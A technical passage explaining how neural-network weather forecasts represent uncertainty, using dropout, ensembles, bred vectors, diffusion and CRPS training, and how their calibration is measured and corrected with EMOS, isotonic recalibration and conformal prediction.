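The larger problem is that the output gives a separate distribution for each place and doesn't show which outcomes occur together. The network needs a single state of the atmosphere as input for its next step, and drawing a value independently at every grid point would produce speckle instead of a realistic weather map. The method therefore suits forecasts at a fixed lead time, or corrections to a finished forecast. Lerch (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for data-driven weather prediction*, reports skilful probabilities from adding uncertainty afterwards to the output of a single-forecast network.

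### Varying the network

Dropout randomly switches off a share of a network's internal units, often 10%, at each training step so that the network doesn't depend too heavily on any one of them. Developers normally leave all units on after training. In Monte Carlo dropout, they keep switching units off at random while forecasting, so 50 runs from the same starting state use 50 different versions of the network and give 50 different forecasts.

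Early weather ensembles of this kind were much too narrow. Write $f_\xi$ for the forecast with a random set of units $\xi$ switched off, and $\bar f$ for the average over all such sets. The squared error of a random run is, on average,

$$E_\xi\big[(f_\xi - y)^2\big] = (\bar f - y)^2 + \mathrm{Var}_\xi(f_\xi)$$

The variation between runs adds to the loss and brings no benefit, so training pushes it down.

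Rühling Cachay, Watson-Parris and Yu (2026), in *U-Cast*, show that the training objective is the main cause. They first trained a network on absolute error, then briefly on the CRPS with dropout active. On a coarse 1.5° grid, four such networks combined had a lower CRPS than ECMWF's physics ensemble for 92.9% of pairs of variable and lead time, and roughly matched GenCast. A single network's range of forecasts was still slightly too narrow at short and medium lead times, probably because its random versions share most of their parameters and so make similar errors. A dropout rate of 5% gave better calibration than 10% or 15%.

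A deep ensemble trains the same design several times from different random initial parameters. The resulting networks differ only where the training data don't determine the answer. Mahesh, Collins and colleagues (*Huge ensembles*, 2025) trained 34 networks and found that the spread of five-day forecasts stopped growing at about 29 networks. Each network has 1.1 billion parameters and took 16 hours to train on 256 graphics processors, so the 29 they kept took about 119,000 processor-hours.

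Training on squared error pushes each of these networks toward predicting the conditional mean. The spread among their forecasts therefore reflects uncertainty in the model but not the weather's own randomness. As expected, the ensemble of 29 had too little spread at early lead times.

Bayesian layers represent uncertainty about the model within a single network. They replace each parameter with a distribution that has a centre and a width, and every run draws a new set of parameters. Training balances the fit to the data against a penalty for moving away from an initial assumption about the parameters, called the prior. This is in principle the cleanest way to represent model uncertainty, but exact calculation is infeasible for networks with hundreds of millions of parameters, and the common approximations ignore most correlations between parameters. The widths also shrink as training data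 accumulate, which is correct for uncertainty about the model. More data do not reduce a storm's inherent unpredictability, so Bayesian layers need another mechanism to represent it.

### Disturbing the starting state

A developer can also leave a finished network unchanged and alter what goes into it. Adding plain random noise to the starting map works badly, because the forecasts stay too close together. Mahesh and colleagues instead used bred vectors, a technique that the US weather service once used for its physics-based ensemble. It finds the disturbances that grow fastest in the current weather:

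1. Take the weather from a few six-hour steps before the forecast starts and add smooth random noise to one field, the height of the 500 hPa pressure surface.
2. Run the network from the disturbed map and from the original map.
3. Subtract one result from the other. The difference now involves every variable, in patterns that the network's own dynamics produced.
4. Shrink the difference to a set size, add it to the recorded weather at the next step, and repeat until the forecast's starting time.

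The team scaled each bred vector, a disturbance to the starting state, to 0.35 times the network's typical error at 48 hours, a factor they tuned on forecasts for 2018. They added and subtracted each vector to make two starting states. In one example, the temperature disturbance averaged 0.56 °C over land and 0.27 °C over the ocean.

Bred vectors and multiple networks compensate for each other's weaknesses. With one network and 29 bred vectors, the ensemble was too narrow at three to five days, when model uncertainty matters more. With 29 networks and one bred vector each (58 members), the spread-skill ratio came close to 1. On new forecasts for 2020, the combined ensemble was still too narrow at early lead times for every variable shown except 500 hPa height. Measured by CRPS, it was about 12 to 18 hours of lead time behind ECMWF's physics ensemble on four of five variables.

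Training takes most of the computing, and CW3E's *Toward Calibrated Ensembles of Neural Weather Model Forecasts* (2025) describes a way to get many networks with less of it. CW3E, a research centre for extreme weather at the University of California San Diego, saved 90 copies of a network at different points in training. Applying six bred vectors to each copy gave 540 ensemble members. The system produced five-day global forecasts in five minutes on one graphics processor, with lower errors and better calibration than the neural-network systems it was compared with. The paper's example is an atmospheric river, a long band of moist air, that reached California in April 2018. The ensemble followed the event well, but one event can't test calibration. The 540 members also aren't independent, since the 90 copies share much of their training.

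Blurring also reduces the spread of these ensembles. Mahesh and colleagues found that larger networks, which compress the map less internally, had better spread. They also avoided training the networks across several forecast steps. Their forecasts lost fine detail in the first 24 hours, then kept a constant level of detail out to 15 days.

### Diffusion

GenCast, Google's first ensemble network, generates each possible outcome from random noise. In training, the program adds noise of a random strength to a map of the recorded weather 12 hours ahead. The network receives this noisy map and the two preceding weather states, and learns to estimate the clean map by minimizing a squared error.

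GenCast starts from a map of pure noise, estimates the clean map, removes part of the noise, and repeats. The final clean map is its forecast for 12 hours ahead. GenCast then takes that map as input and starts again from fresh noise to forecast the next 12 hours. Different noise produces a different ensemble member.

Training on squared error doesn't blur the final forecast here, because the noisy map narrows down the answer. Suppose a low-pressure system could end up in either of two places. At first the noise hides everything, and the best estimate is a blurred average of both. As the noise is removed, the map by chance favours one place slightly. The next estimate leans that way, and by the last rounds only one position is consistent with the map. Across many ensemble members, the low should appear in each place about as often as its probability implies.

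*GenCast* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2023) reports that its model makes a 15-day forecast on a 0.25° grid in eight minutes. The model was more skilful than ECMWF's physics ensemble on 97.4% of 1,320 targets, such as temperature at one height and one lead time.

A diffusion model represents the weather's randomness but, because it uses a single trained network, leaves out model uncertainty. It is also normally trained on one step at a time, so the loss doesn't measure whether the spread after ten days matches the error after ten days, and a small shortfall in spread at each step can accumulate. The repeated denoising is slow, though still much faster than a physics simulation.

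### Training on the CRPS with injected noise

AIFS ENS and FGN produce each ensemble member with one network run per time step. The network receives random numbers and is trained on the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), so that different random numbers lead to suitably different forecasts.

In training, both networks produce only two members, $x_1$ and $x_2$, from the same starting state. The fair CRPS for two members is

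$$\tfrac12|x_1-y| + \tfrac12|x_2-y| - \tfrac12|x_1-x_2|$$

The first two terms pull both members towards the outcome $y$, and the last lowers the loss when the members differ. The loss is zero if the outcome falls between the two members, and otherwise it is the distance from the outcome to the nearer one.

The town will get either 20 mm of rain or none, with equal chances. If the network always forecasts 10 mm, both members are 10 mm away from the outcome and the loss is 10. If each member is independently 0 or 20 mm with equal chances, the loss is 20 when both members are wrong, which happens a quarter of the time, and zero otherwise, so it averages 5. Unlike squared error, this loss is lower for the realistic forecasts than for forecasting the average.

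The members have to be independent. If a network could always make one member dry and the other wet, its loss would be zero whatever happened, and it could widen the gap indefinitely without a penalty. It can't do this because each member gets its own random numbers and no information about the other. If the network spreads its forecasts too widely, both members will often land far from the outcome on the same side, which raises the loss.

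The fair version matters a great deal with so few members. The ordinary CRPS halves the last term for two members, to $\tfrac14|x_1-x_2|$. If the true outcomes follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the network gets the centre right, its best spread $s$ under a loss that counts a fraction $k$ of the full spread term is

$$s = \sigma\,\frac{k}{\sqrt{2-k^2}}$$

The fair score has $k=1$, which gives $s=\sigma$. The ordinary two-member score has $k=\tfrac12$, which gives $s=0.38\,\sigma$, so the ensemble is badly overconfident. With the fair score, two members are enough. Rühling Cachay and colleagues gained little from using four.

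AIFS ENS adds its noise in the middle part of the network, after an encoder has reduced the weather map to a coarser internal grid. ECMWF trained it on ERA5 for 1979 to 2017 and then on its own operational analyses for 2016 to 2023. Its members also start from the altered states used by the physics ensemble, so it represents uncertainty in the starting state. According to Lang and Magnusson, even the control member, which starts from the unaltered analysis, includes random variation.

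FGN uses just 32 random numbers per member and time step. They adjust how the network scales its internal signals, in the same way at every point on the globe. Alet and colleagues describe this as drawing a new set of network parameters:

$$\theta = \theta^* + \Delta\,\epsilon$$

The fixed parameters are $\theta^*$, the random numbers are $\epsilon$, and $\Delta$ is a learned matrix that sets how strongly each random number affects each parameter. Unlike the parameter spread in a Bayesian layer, which has a similar form, $\Delta$ doesn't shrink as data accumulate, because FGN learns its size from how much the weather varies. To represent model uncertainty, Google trained four separate FGN networks, each supplying 14 of the 56 members.

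The CRPS used in training scores every place and variable separately, so a network could score well with maps whose values don't fit together. FGN appears to avoid this because just 32 random numbers produce the variation in its 87 million output values. Changing one of them to make Lisbon wetter changes the rest of the map too. When Alet and colleagues averaged forecasts over areas from 120 to 3,828 km wide, FGN's CRPS was on average 8.7% better than GenCast's. It was also 4.8% better for wind speed, which depends on two separately forecast components.

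Some FGN humidity maps have a faint honeycomb pattern that matches the network's internal mesh, and Alet and colleagues suspect that the limit of 32 numbers may be slightly too tight. Training can also go wrong by chance. One of the four networks produced unstable forecasts, so the team discarded it and trained another.

### NeuralGCM

NeuralGCM combines a conventional solver for the equations of large-scale air motion with neural networks that estimate the effects of processes too small or too complicated for the solver's grid, such as clouds. The system adds these estimates to the solver's result. In the ensemble version, random numbers enter through the networks, and the training loss includes the CRPS. The solver constrains how a disturbance spreads from place to place, and the networks determine its size.

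Rühling Cachay and colleagues note that systems with a physics core are hard to scale to finer grids. The physics core also does not ensure calibration. Asch and colleagues tested a version fine-tuned on satellite measurements of rain and found that its prediction intervals for rain at levels below 90% contained more observations than they should have.

The table shows which uncertainties each method represents. "In part" under the starting state means the network learns which outcomes follow an imperfect analysis, but the method doesn't alter the analysis itself.

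| Method | Starting state | Model | Weather itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted distribution | In part | No | Yes |
| Dropout, trained on squared error | No | In part | No |
| Deep ensemble or Bayesian layers, trained on squared error | No | Yes | No |
| Bred vectors | Yes | No | No |
| Diffusion (GenCast) | In part | No | Yes |
| CRPS with noise (AIFS ENS) | Yes | No | Yes |
| CRPS with noise and four networks (FGN) | In part | Yes | Yes |
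| NeuralGCM ensemble | In part | No | Yes |

### Measured spread

Alet and colleagues compared FGN with the operational version of GenCast on forecasts for 2023, using 56 members each and HRES-fc0 as the record of what happened. FGN's spread-skill ratio was close to 1 at all lead times. GenCast's calibration was good but slightly poorer over the first five to seven days. FGN also had a better CRPS on 99.9% of targets, by 6.5% on average. A single, smaller FGN network that used GenCast's 12-hour steps still had a 4% better CRPS than GenCast, so most of the advantage doesn't depend on having four networks.

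AIFS ENS may have too much spread in the upper air partly because it includes some of the starting error twice. Its members start from altered states, but the noise it learned from imperfect analyses already covers part of that error. FGN's result fits this explanation, because its members all start from the same analysis.

Asch and colleagues found less favourable results for five-day forecasts of surface temperature and rain from 2022 to 2024. The 90% intervals of GenCast, AIFS ENS and NeuralGCM mostly contained fewer than 90% of observations. Part of the shortfall may come from how the researchers calculated percentiles from small ensembles. The result doesn't contradict the excess spread in the upper air, because AIFS ENS can have too much spread several kilometres up and too little at the ground.

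NOAA's HRRRCast, a network that forecasts storms over the contiguous United States on a 3 km grid, provides a direct comparison of diffusion and CRPS training. *Towards Operational Data-Driven Regional Weather Forecasting* (Carpenter, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which uses diffusion. Its ensemble members all start from the same state. To keep them from staying too similar, NOAA also shifts the timing of the global forecast that guides each member at the edges of the region. The shift grows by one hour for every 12 hours of lead time after the first 12.

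Carpenter and colleagues then trained a second network on the CRPS, with 32 random numbers and two training members as in FGN, and ran a ten-member ensemble with each network. The CRPS ensemble stayed closer to a ratio of 1 for most variables and lead times, while the diffusion ensemble was consistently too narrow. (A perfect ten-member ensemble scores about 0.95 if the ratio leaves out the correction for ensemble size.) Both were too narrow for rain and for radar reflectivity, a measure of storm intensity. These variables matter most for severe weather, and heavy storms are rare in the training data.

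They kept diffusion anyway because it preserved sharper and more coherent storms, though sharper storms aren't necessarily realistic. Compared with radar, HRRRCast broke strong storms into too many pieces, while NOAA's physics model merged them into too few. HRRRCast put the storms closer to the right place than the physics model did.

HRRRCast's overconfidence also affected its forecasts of the heaviest rain less than one might expect. From late July to early October 2026, Carpenter and colleagues compared it with HREF, NOAA's physics-based storm ensemble, on three-hour rainfall. HREF's spread was too wide, and HRRRCast's was much too narrow. For light rain, HREF's probabilities were close to the observed frequencies, while HRRRCast was overconfident. When HREF gave its highest probabilities for totals above 25.4 mm, that much rain fell only about 16% of the time, compared with about 39%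 for HRRRCast. Both were overconfident at these totals, but HRRRCast was more reliable despite its worse spread.

### Spread at small scales

Forecast spread can have the right size without growing in the right way. Kim, Ryu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *A spectral test of the butterfly effect and physical consistency*, using GenCast forecasts from throughout 2021. They split the winds at jet-stream height into patterns of different widths and tracked the energy at each width over the course of the forecast. They did the same for HRES and ECMWF's physics ensemble.

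At the scale of highs, lows and typhoons, GenCast's spread grew much as it does in the real atmosphere, although growth was weak at the very largest scales. Below about 400 km, its behaviour was unrealistic. Energy in the smallest patterns rose slowly and levelled off, as it would in random noise, whereas in the physics models it drains away over time. The rotating part of the wind and the part that flows together or apart also became equal in strength, another sign of noise, because in the real atmosphere their strengths differ at certain scales. On maps, a texture like television static hid the sharp edges of the jet stream.

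According to *Good Forecast, Missing Physics*, an account of the study for general readers, the researchers suspected that noise left over from the diffusion process caused the flattening. But they also found it in AIFS ENS, which doesn't use diffusion. Random inputs may therefore be enough to cause it, with or without diffusion.

GenCast still outscores ECMWF's physics ensemble on most targets, so a forecast can evidently be well calibrated on common measures without the right physics. In the real atmosphere, small errors grow quickly around storms and then spread to larger scales. GenCast doesn't have to reproduce this process, because it learns from decades of examples how widely the weather varies after 12 hours. The small scales also contribute little to most scores. If they make up 5% of the error variance at each place, removing them would lower the spread by only 2.5%, and replacing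 them with noise of the same variance would not change the spread-skill ratio.

Differences between neighbouring places would reveal the problem. Suppose small-scale wind errors at two nearby points have a correlation of 0.9. The variance of the difference between them is then 0.2 times the variance at one point. With pure noise, which is uncorrelated between points, it is 2 times the variance at one point, ten times too large. Checking that wind speeds are calibrated at each point would not detect this error, which matters to anyone who needs the change in wind across a short distance.

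Missing physics is also a risk when conditions change. A network that learned the right spread from past weather has no physical law to determine how that spread should change in a warmer climate, and Rühling Cachay and colleagues warn against expecting U-Cast to perform well there. Physics-based forecasts can be miscalibrated too, as HREF's heavy-rain probabilities are. In a familiar climate, for a quantity that forecasters can check, measured coverage is better evidence of reliability than physical realism. Realism matters more when there are no records to measure coverage against.

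## Correcting a forecast's uncertainty after training

Forecasters can use measured coverage to correct a forecast as well as to judge it. They compare past forecasts with what happened and use the results to adjust the next forecast's probabilities. Meteorologists call this post-processing. It doesn't change the forecasting system itself, so it works for both neural networks and physics-based models.

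### Isotonic recalibration

Isotonic recalibration changes the probabilities attached to the values in a forecast and leaves the values alone. The algorithm that Kuleshov and colleagues proposed needs forecasts in the form of full distributions, and a set of past cases that the network did not train on:

1. For each past case, calculate the PIT value $F_t(y_t)$.
2. For each probability $p$, find the share of past cases with a PIT value of $p$ or less. For a calibrated system this share is $p$.
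3. Fit a curve $R$ to these shares, with the requirement that it never decreases.
4. In each new forecast, replace every probability $F(y)$ with $R(F(y))$.

In their example, only 80 of 100 outcomes fell below the forecasts' 95% quantile, so the algorithm relabels that quantile as 80%. A bell-curve forecast half as wide as it should be would give almost exactly this result. With such a forecast, the value that 95% of outcomes actually fall below is the quantile labelled 99.95%.

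Relabelling quantiles is better suited to full predicted distributions than to small ensembles that are much too narrow. The highest member of a 50-member ensemble sits at about the 98% level, and relabelling can't move that member outwards. A full distribution also includes more extreme quantiles, such as the 99.95% quantile.

Kuleshov and colleagues prove that the result is calibrated given enough independent cases drawn from the same conditions. They tested the method on eight data sets unrelated to weather, with 194 to 8,192 examples each. For an approximate Bayesian neural network, the calibration error fell on all eight, in one case from 0.205 to 0.017. For a simpler linear model, it fell on six and rose slightly on two, which can happen because the correction is estimated from limited data. The algorithm fits one curve for all conditions, so if a network's intervals are too narrow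 in winter and too wide in summer, both seasons get the same compromise correction.

### Ensemble model output statistics

Ensemble model output statistics, or EMOS, replaces the members with a smooth probability curve. For temperature this is usually a bell curve with

$$\text{centre} = a + b\,\bar x, \qquad \text{variance} = c + d\,S^2$$

Here $\bar x$ is the mean of the members and $S^2$ is their variance. The forecaster chooses the four coefficients that give the lowest average CRPS over recent forecasts, typically from the last 30 or 60 days.

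The coefficients $a$ and $b$ correct the centre, $c$ adds a constant variance for uncertainty missing from the ensemble, and $d$ rescales the ensemble variance, which changes from day to day. Suppose the fit gives $a=-0.5$, $b=1$, $c=0.8$ and $d=1.2$, and today's members have a mean of 12 °C and a variance of 0.5 °C². The corrected centre is 11.5 °C and the corrected variance is 1.4 °C², so the 90% interval is 11.5 ± 1.9 °C. A bell curve with the raw mean and variance would give 12 ± 1.2 °C.

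EMOS can also correct Dirkson and Buehner's faulty ensemble. With $b=0.5$, $d=0.25$ and $a$ equal to half the normal temperature, it halves every departure from normal and reduces the spread to match.

The forecaster has to choose the shape of the curve. Kocsis and Baran (2026), in *AI and physics-based weather forecasting*, cut the bell curve off at zero for wind speed. For rain, Asch and colleagues used a skewed curve whose position and width depend on the members' mean, the share of dry members and the average distance between members. This curve has six coefficients per grid point, so they fitted it to data from a block of nine neighbouring points. Quantile regression avoids choosing a shape by fitting each quantile separately, but it has many more coefficients and needs more data.

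### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses past forecast errors to adjust the width of new forecast intervals, without assuming that the errors follow a particular distribution. Gibbs and Candès (2021) describe the basic version in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*. Each past interval is scored by how far the observation fell outside it, or by minus the distance to the nearer end if the observation fell inside. For an interval of 14 to 19 °C, an observation of 20 °C scores 1 and an observation of 16 °C scores −2. The forecaster then moves both ends of the next interval outwards by roughly the 90th percentile of the past scores, or inwards if that percentile is negative.

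With $n$ past cases and a target miss rate $\alpha$, the probability that the new interval contains the observation is

$$\frac{\lceil n(1-\alpha)\rceil}{n+1}$$

where the half-brackets mean rounding up. For a 90% target this is exactly 90% with 99 past cases and 87% with 30. The formula requires the new case to be exchangeable with the past ones, meaning that their order carries no information. Weather rarely meets this condition. A margin from summer errors may be too small in winter, and an upgrade to the model changes its errors overnight.

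Gibbs and Candès therefore proposed updating the correction after every forecast. A simpler rule comes from Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani (2023), in *Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction*. Let $c_t$ be the padding added to both ends of the interval for forecast $t$, and let $\text{err}_t$ be 1 if the observation falls outside and 0 if it falls inside. Then

$$c_{t+1} = c_t + \eta\,(\text{err}_t - \alpha)$$

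For a 90% interval, $\alpha$ is 0.1. Suppose the step $\eta$ is 0.1 K (a kelvin is the same size as a degree Celsius). A miss adds 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 K to the padding, and a hit removes 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 K. One miss therefore balances nine hits. If the interval covers only 80% of observations, the average change per forecast is

$$0.2 \times 0.09 - 0.8 \times 0.01 = 0.01 \text{ K}$$

at each end. At 90% coverage the average change is zero, and at 95% the padding shrinks by 0.005 K per forecast.

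If errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.5 K, raising coverage from 80% to 90% takes about 0.55 K of extra padding. The rule needs about 40 forecasts on average to add half of this padding, and it adds the rest more slowly.

A larger step would speed this up but make the interval jumpier. Angelopoulos and colleagues usually set the step to a tenth of the largest recent score. *Efficient conformal prediction intervals for time series* (2026) shows that after a sudden change, aggressive settings restore coverage quickly but can make coverage and width oscillate, while slow ones can leave intervals too narrow for a long time. Its method combines several settings.

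A forecaster can also predict the next error and adjust the interval in advance. Angelopoulos and colleagues did this for forecasts of weekly COVID-19 deaths in California, using errors from all 50 states. During one winter wave, deaths fell outside the original 80% intervals in 8 of 10 weeks and outside the corrected ones in 3. Weather forecast errors also spread between neighbouring places, so the same method might work for them.

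### The long-run guarantee

The guarantee for the online rule comes from adding up its updates. Over $T$ forecasts, the padding changes by

$$c_{T+1} - c_1 = \eta \sum_{t=1}^{T} (\text{err}_t - \alpha)$$

Dividing by $\eta T$ gives the share of misses:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{err}_t = \alpha + \frac{c_{T+1}-c_1}{\eta T}$$

This follows from arithmetic and assumes nothing about the weather. The gap between the share of misses and 10% is limited by how far the padding has drifted from its starting value.

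The padding can't drift forever if the possible temperatures, and the raw ends of the interval, all lie within some range of width $b$. Once the padding exceeds $b$, the interval spans the whole range, so the next observation must be a hit and the padding shrinks. Once it falls below $-b$, the interval is empty, which counts as a miss, and the padding grows. Starting from zero, the share of misses therefore differs from $\alpha$ by at most

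$$\frac{b+\eta}{\eta T}$$

which approaches zero as forecasts accumulate. Asch and colleagues extended the proof to weather forecasts, whose outcomes arrive late. If the outcome takes $\tau$ steps to arrive, $\eta$ in the numerator becomes $\tau\eta$.

The conditions are mild. The quantity being forecast must have limits, but they don't need to be known. Every outcome must eventually be observed, and the rule must be allowed to issue very wide or empty intervals. The original forecast can be very poor, and the climate can change.

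The bound is weak over the time spans that matter. With a 60 K range, a step of 0.1 K and three years of daily five-day forecasts, it allows coverage to differ from the 90% target by up to 55 percentage points. The bookkeeping formula is more useful because a forecaster can put the actual padding into it. If the padding is 1 K different at the end of those three years than at the start, coverage was within one percentage point of 90%.

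The guarantee also covers only the average over time. Infinitely wide intervals on nine days out of ten and an empty one on the tenth would satisfy a 90% target. Angelopoulos and colleagues note that guaranteeing coverage at each single time, with no assumptions about the data, would require infinitely wide intervals. Guarantees over shorter periods need some assumptions. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) gives bounds on short-term coverage and drops three assumptions of the 2021 result that rarely hold in practice, including that the size of the change is known in advance.

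### A test on three weather systems

Asch and colleagues applied the online rule to GenCast, AIFS ENS and NeuralGCM. They used forecasts from 2021 to build a record of errors, then stepped through 2022 to 2024, correcting each forecast using only outcomes that would have been known by then. They checked 12-hour rainfall and temperature near the ground, mainly in forecasts for five days ahead. They compared the forecasts with ERA5, except for NeuralGCM's rainfall, which they compared with satellite estimates.

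They ran the rule in the form Gibbs and Candès proposed. It keeps the past year's scores and moves the percentile it reads from them, instead of moving the padding in kelvins. With their step of 0.01, a miss shifts the percentile by 0.9 points and a hit shifts it back by 0.1. The same step therefore works in Siberia, where errors are large, and over a tropical ocean, where they are small.

The raw 90% intervals were mostly too narrow, and their coverage varied by region. Coverage was furthest from 90% in places such as the Andes and India for GenCast's temperature forecasts, central Africa for AIFS ENS's temperature forecasts, and the Sahara for NeuralGCM's rain forecasts. The correction brought coverage closer to 90% at the vast majority of grid points, and brought the global average almost exactly to 90% for all three systems. It also worked at other coverage levels and at lead times from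 1 to 15 days, and it narrowed intervals that were too wide.

One exception was NeuralGCM's rain forecasts over Antarctica, where coverage stayed too high. Both ends of the interval and the observed rainfall are often zero there, so only empty intervals would lower coverage. The researchers sensibly chose not to issue them, but this means one condition of the guarantee no longer holds.

Asch and colleagues report that coverage came within one percentage point of the target in days and within a tenth of a point in about a month. These figures must be averages over many places, because they ran NeuralGCM every three days, and the ten or so forecasts this gives for one place in a month can measure coverage only in steps of about ten points. Checking the intervals for a single town would take much longer.

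Asch and colleagues also fitted EMOS to the same forecasts. It generally improved calibration, but the conformal intervals came closer to the target coverage at nearly every level. However, the setup favoured conformal prediction, because the online rule drew on a year of past scores while EMOS used 30 days. AIFS ENS ran only twice a week in this experiment, so EMOS had about nine forecasts from which to estimate four coefficients for temperature. Kocsis and Baran found that even 30 days of daily forecasts were too few for stable wind corrections beyond ten days ahead. Asch and colleagues acknowledge that a more careful EMOS would be a stronger competitor, though it would still lack a coverage guarantee.

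Conformal prediction barely changed the CRPS and generally improved the spread-skill ratio, so the better coverage did not come from needlessly wide intervals. The small change also shows that the CRPS is not very sensitive to calibration. For a bell-shaped forecast with the right centre, widening the curve to raise coverage from 80% to 90% lowers the CRPS by little more than 1%.

Asch and colleagues also examined days with extreme weather, when the observation exceeded the 95th percentile of past weather for that place and date. Before correction, coverage was worse on these days for every system. This alone does not prove a fault, because selecting days by their outcome lowers coverage even for a perfect forecast. The correction helped for extreme temperatures but only marginally for extreme rain.

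### How much of the shortfall comes from ensemble size

Some of the missing coverage may be due to small ensembles. If Asch and colleagues used the common percentile rule, ensemble size accounts for about seven points of AIFS ENS's shortfall and three of GenCast's. ECMWF's operational system has 50 members instead of the experiment's 25, so ensemble size would reduce its coverage by only about three and a half points.

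Ranking the two systems by raw coverage would then be unfair to AIFS ENS. The benefit of the conformal correction would also look larger than it is, because it corrects errors from the percentile rule as well as errors in the forecast.

Ensemble size can't explain the regional pattern, however. For temperature, the rule lowers a perfect ensemble's coverage by the same amount in the Andes as over the Pacific. Where coverage differs strongly between regions, as GenCast's did between land and ocean, the network must be responsible. NeuralGCM's rain intervals also erred in the opposite direction, by containing too many observations. Asch and colleagues argue that even an ensemble with unlimited members would not be calibrated, because the networks have structural errors. That is very likely right, but they did not vary the number of members, so their results don't show how much of the miscalibration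 is structural.

Kocsis and Baran avoid the problem by measuring coverage for the full range of the ensemble members. With 50 members, that range should contain 49/51 of observations, or 96.08%, and no interpolation is needed.

### Correcting ECMWF's networks

Australia's Bureau of Meteorology tested whether its existing post-processing for physics-based models would work on a neural network. In *Post-processing improves accuracy of Artificial Intelligence weather forecasts*, Trotta, Johnson and colleagues (2025) ran ECMWF's single-forecast AIFS through the Bureau's system, IMPROVER, without changing any settings. They did the same with HRES and the IFS ensemble, and compared the results with observations from 569 Australian weather stations from April to July 2024.

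IMPROVER first removes the average error of the last 30 days at each grid point. It then converts the forecast into probabilities of exceeding a set of thresholds. A single forecast of 2.1 °C would imply a 100% chance of exceeding 2 °C, so the system instead assigns a probability between 0% and 100% based on the forecast's distance from the threshold. Finally, it corrects these probabilities with a method closely related to isotonic recalibration. For each threshold, it sorts the last 30 days of forecasts into seven bins by stated probability, calculates how often the threshold was exceeded in each bin, and joins the points with straight lines.

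Correction improved the accuracy of AIFS about as much as that of the physics models, in some cases by the equivalent of a few days of lead time. The corrected AIFS clearly outperformed the corrected HRES for temperature and humidity after the first few days. Early in the forecast, its CRPS for these quantities was also close to that of the corrected 50-member ensemble, even though AIFS makes only one forecast. The three corrected systems were about equally reliable twelve hours ahead. Trotta and colleagues did not publish reliability curves for longer lead times, where representing uncertainty with a single forecast would be hardest.

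A blend of all three systems had a significantly better CRPS than a blend of the two physics models, but was generally less sharp. Blending doesn't preserve calibration. Suppose two calibrated forecasters each give an 80% chance of rain, for independent reasons, at a place where it rains half the time. The true chance is then 94%, so their average of 80% is too cautious. Trotta and colleagues suggest recalibrating the blend.

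Kocsis and Baran compared forecasts of wind speed 10 metres above the ground from ECMWF's two ensembles, AIFS ENS and the IFS ensemble. They used observations from 9,246 stations around the world between July and November 2025. They corrected both ensembles with EMOS and with quantile regression, training each method on the previous 60 days. Because the first 60 days were needed for training, the evaluation covers 79 days from 13 September.

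Both raw ensembles were strongly overconfident, and both scored worse on CRPS than a baseline that used the last 50 wind observations at each station. This is not very surprising, because the forecasts describe grid boxes about 9 km wide for the physics model and 30 km wide for the network, and the wind at a station on a ridge or in a sheltered valley can differ from the wind over the whole box. Both corrections removed much of this error, and the corrected forecasts beat the baseline up to day 11.

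The corrections also removed most of the physics model's lead.

| Forecast | CRPS of AIFS ENS relative to IFS ensemble, day 1 | Same, day 10 | Stations with a significant difference, day 1 | Same, day 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 4.6% worse | 3.7% worse | 64% | 53% |
| EMOS | 2.7% worse | 0.1% better | 25% | 16% |
| Quantile regression | 2.8% worse | equal | 26% | 19% |

At every lead time in the tropics, the corrected network was significantly better than the corrected physics model at more stations than it was significantly worse. After correction, the two systems had almost identical coverage, though it was still slightly too low. Much of the difference between the raw forecasts was therefore systematic error, possibly from the network's coarser grid, that two months of observations can remove.

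EMOS had a better CRPS than quantile regression for the first week, but quantile regression gave better coverage throughout. It was also clearly better at the 95th percentile beyond day 7, where the shape of the EMOS curve fitted poorly. A user who cares about strong winds a week or more ahead could choose the wrong method by looking only at the CRPS.

The study covers one variable and part of one year, and both ensembles have been upgraded since. Upgrades like the one in May 2026 are also a practical problem for corrections that rely on recent errors, because a 60-day record still contains errors from the old version for two months afterwards.

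### Limits of these corrections

The conformal rule of Asch and colleagues adds the same padding to both ends of an interval, so it can't correct a bias. Suppose a forecast is 2 °C too warm on average, and its errors have a standard deviation of 1.5 °C around that bias. Removing the bias first would give a 90% interval of ±2.5 °C. Padding alone would require ±3.9 °C, and nearly all the observations outside that interval would be on the cold side. Asch and colleagues suggest separate corrections for the upper and lower ends, which would address this.

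All three methods also correct uncertainty only on average over many situations. In *Reliability of Probabilistic Emulation of Physical Systems*, a conformal correction worked on average over six settings of one simulated system, but coverage of the 90% intervals ranged from 69% to 100% across the individual settings. In weather, if 5% of days are extreme, a 90% interval can cover only half of the observations on those days and still reach about 90% coverage overall by covering 92% on the other days. Guaranteeing coverage on extreme days alone would require enough past examples of them and a way to recognise them in advance.

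Asch and colleagues fit a separate correction for every place, lead time, variable and coverage level. On a 1° grid, temperature and rain at 15 lead times need about two million corrections per coverage level. Each correction takes almost no computing, but the method produces intervals without ensemble members, so users can't tell from its output whether heavy rain in one valley comes with heavy rain in the next. EMOS has the same limitation when fitted separately for each place.

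Forecasters can restore some of these links by drawing, say, 50 values from the corrected distribution at each place. They give the highest value to the member that was highest in the raw ensemble, the next highest to the member that was second, and so on. Each member then has the raw forecast's pattern with a corrected range. The restored links are only as good as those in the raw ensemble. Asch and colleagues also warn that the conformal guarantee would no longer hold after this reordering.

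Diffusion networks that add detail to coarse maps have a similar problem. *Km-scale dynamical downscaling through conformalized latent diffusion models* (2025) applies a conformal correction to ERA5 maps refined to a 2 km grid over Italy, and reports markedly better coverage with stable probabilistic scores. The improvement in coverage applies to each grid point separately.

Every correction needs timely observations. A 15-day forecast can be corrected only by using forecasts issued at least 15 days earlier, so when a heatwave begins, the padding still reflects the weather before it. Trotta and colleagues suspect that this lag is why some bias returned at longer lead times in Australia. A seasonal system that issues one forecast a month would need more than three years to make the 40 updates in the example above, and observations for 2060 will come too late to correct a climate projection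 for that year.

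## Forecasts for weeks and months ahead, trained on CMIP6 simulations

Systems that forecast months ahead have few past cases for training or for correcting their probabilities. ERA5 has fewer than 600 monthly maps for 1973 to 2021, and a network with millions of parameters can memorise that many and still forecast the next month badly. Developers therefore use climate simulations, which supply far more months.

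### Why developers train on simulations

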